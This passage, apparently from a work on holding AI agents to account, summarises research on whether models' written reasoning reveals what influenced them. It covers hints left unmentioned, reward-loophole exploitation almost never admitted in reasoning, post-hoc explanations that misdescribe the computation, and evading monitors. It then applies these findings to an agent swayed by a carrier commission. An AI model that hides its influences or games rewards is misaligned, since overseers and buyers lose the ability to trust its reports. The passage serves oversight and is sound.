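In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It did in 25% of such cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a loophole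 that earned a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six settings it appeared in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

These experiments examined reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An account usually comes afterwards, when the model may have even less evidence of how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the correct answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It may have no access to its own computation, so the incorrect explanation need not have been a lie.

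Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have trouble hiding what they are doing in such cases. A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question, or act on a commission from a carrier, without writing anything down. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

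A simple calculation shows how little a silent explanation proves. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a commission determined the agent's choice of carrier. Suppose also that the agent mentions a commission in 25% of the cases where it was decisive, and never otherwise. If the explanation doesn't mention one, the probability that it was decisive falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%.

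In the information phase, then, an account-taker should treat a model's explanation as a claim to check. Records of what the agent received, which tools it used and what it sent are better evidence, provided that ordinary software keeps them and the model cannot alter them. An investigator can also run a test that is impossible with a human witness. If the seller has kept the same version of the model and the original inputs, the investigator can remove the commission and rerun the decision many times to see whether the choice changes. The buyer has neither the model nor the inputs, so the seller would have to commit in advance to keeping both and letting an independent investigator use them.
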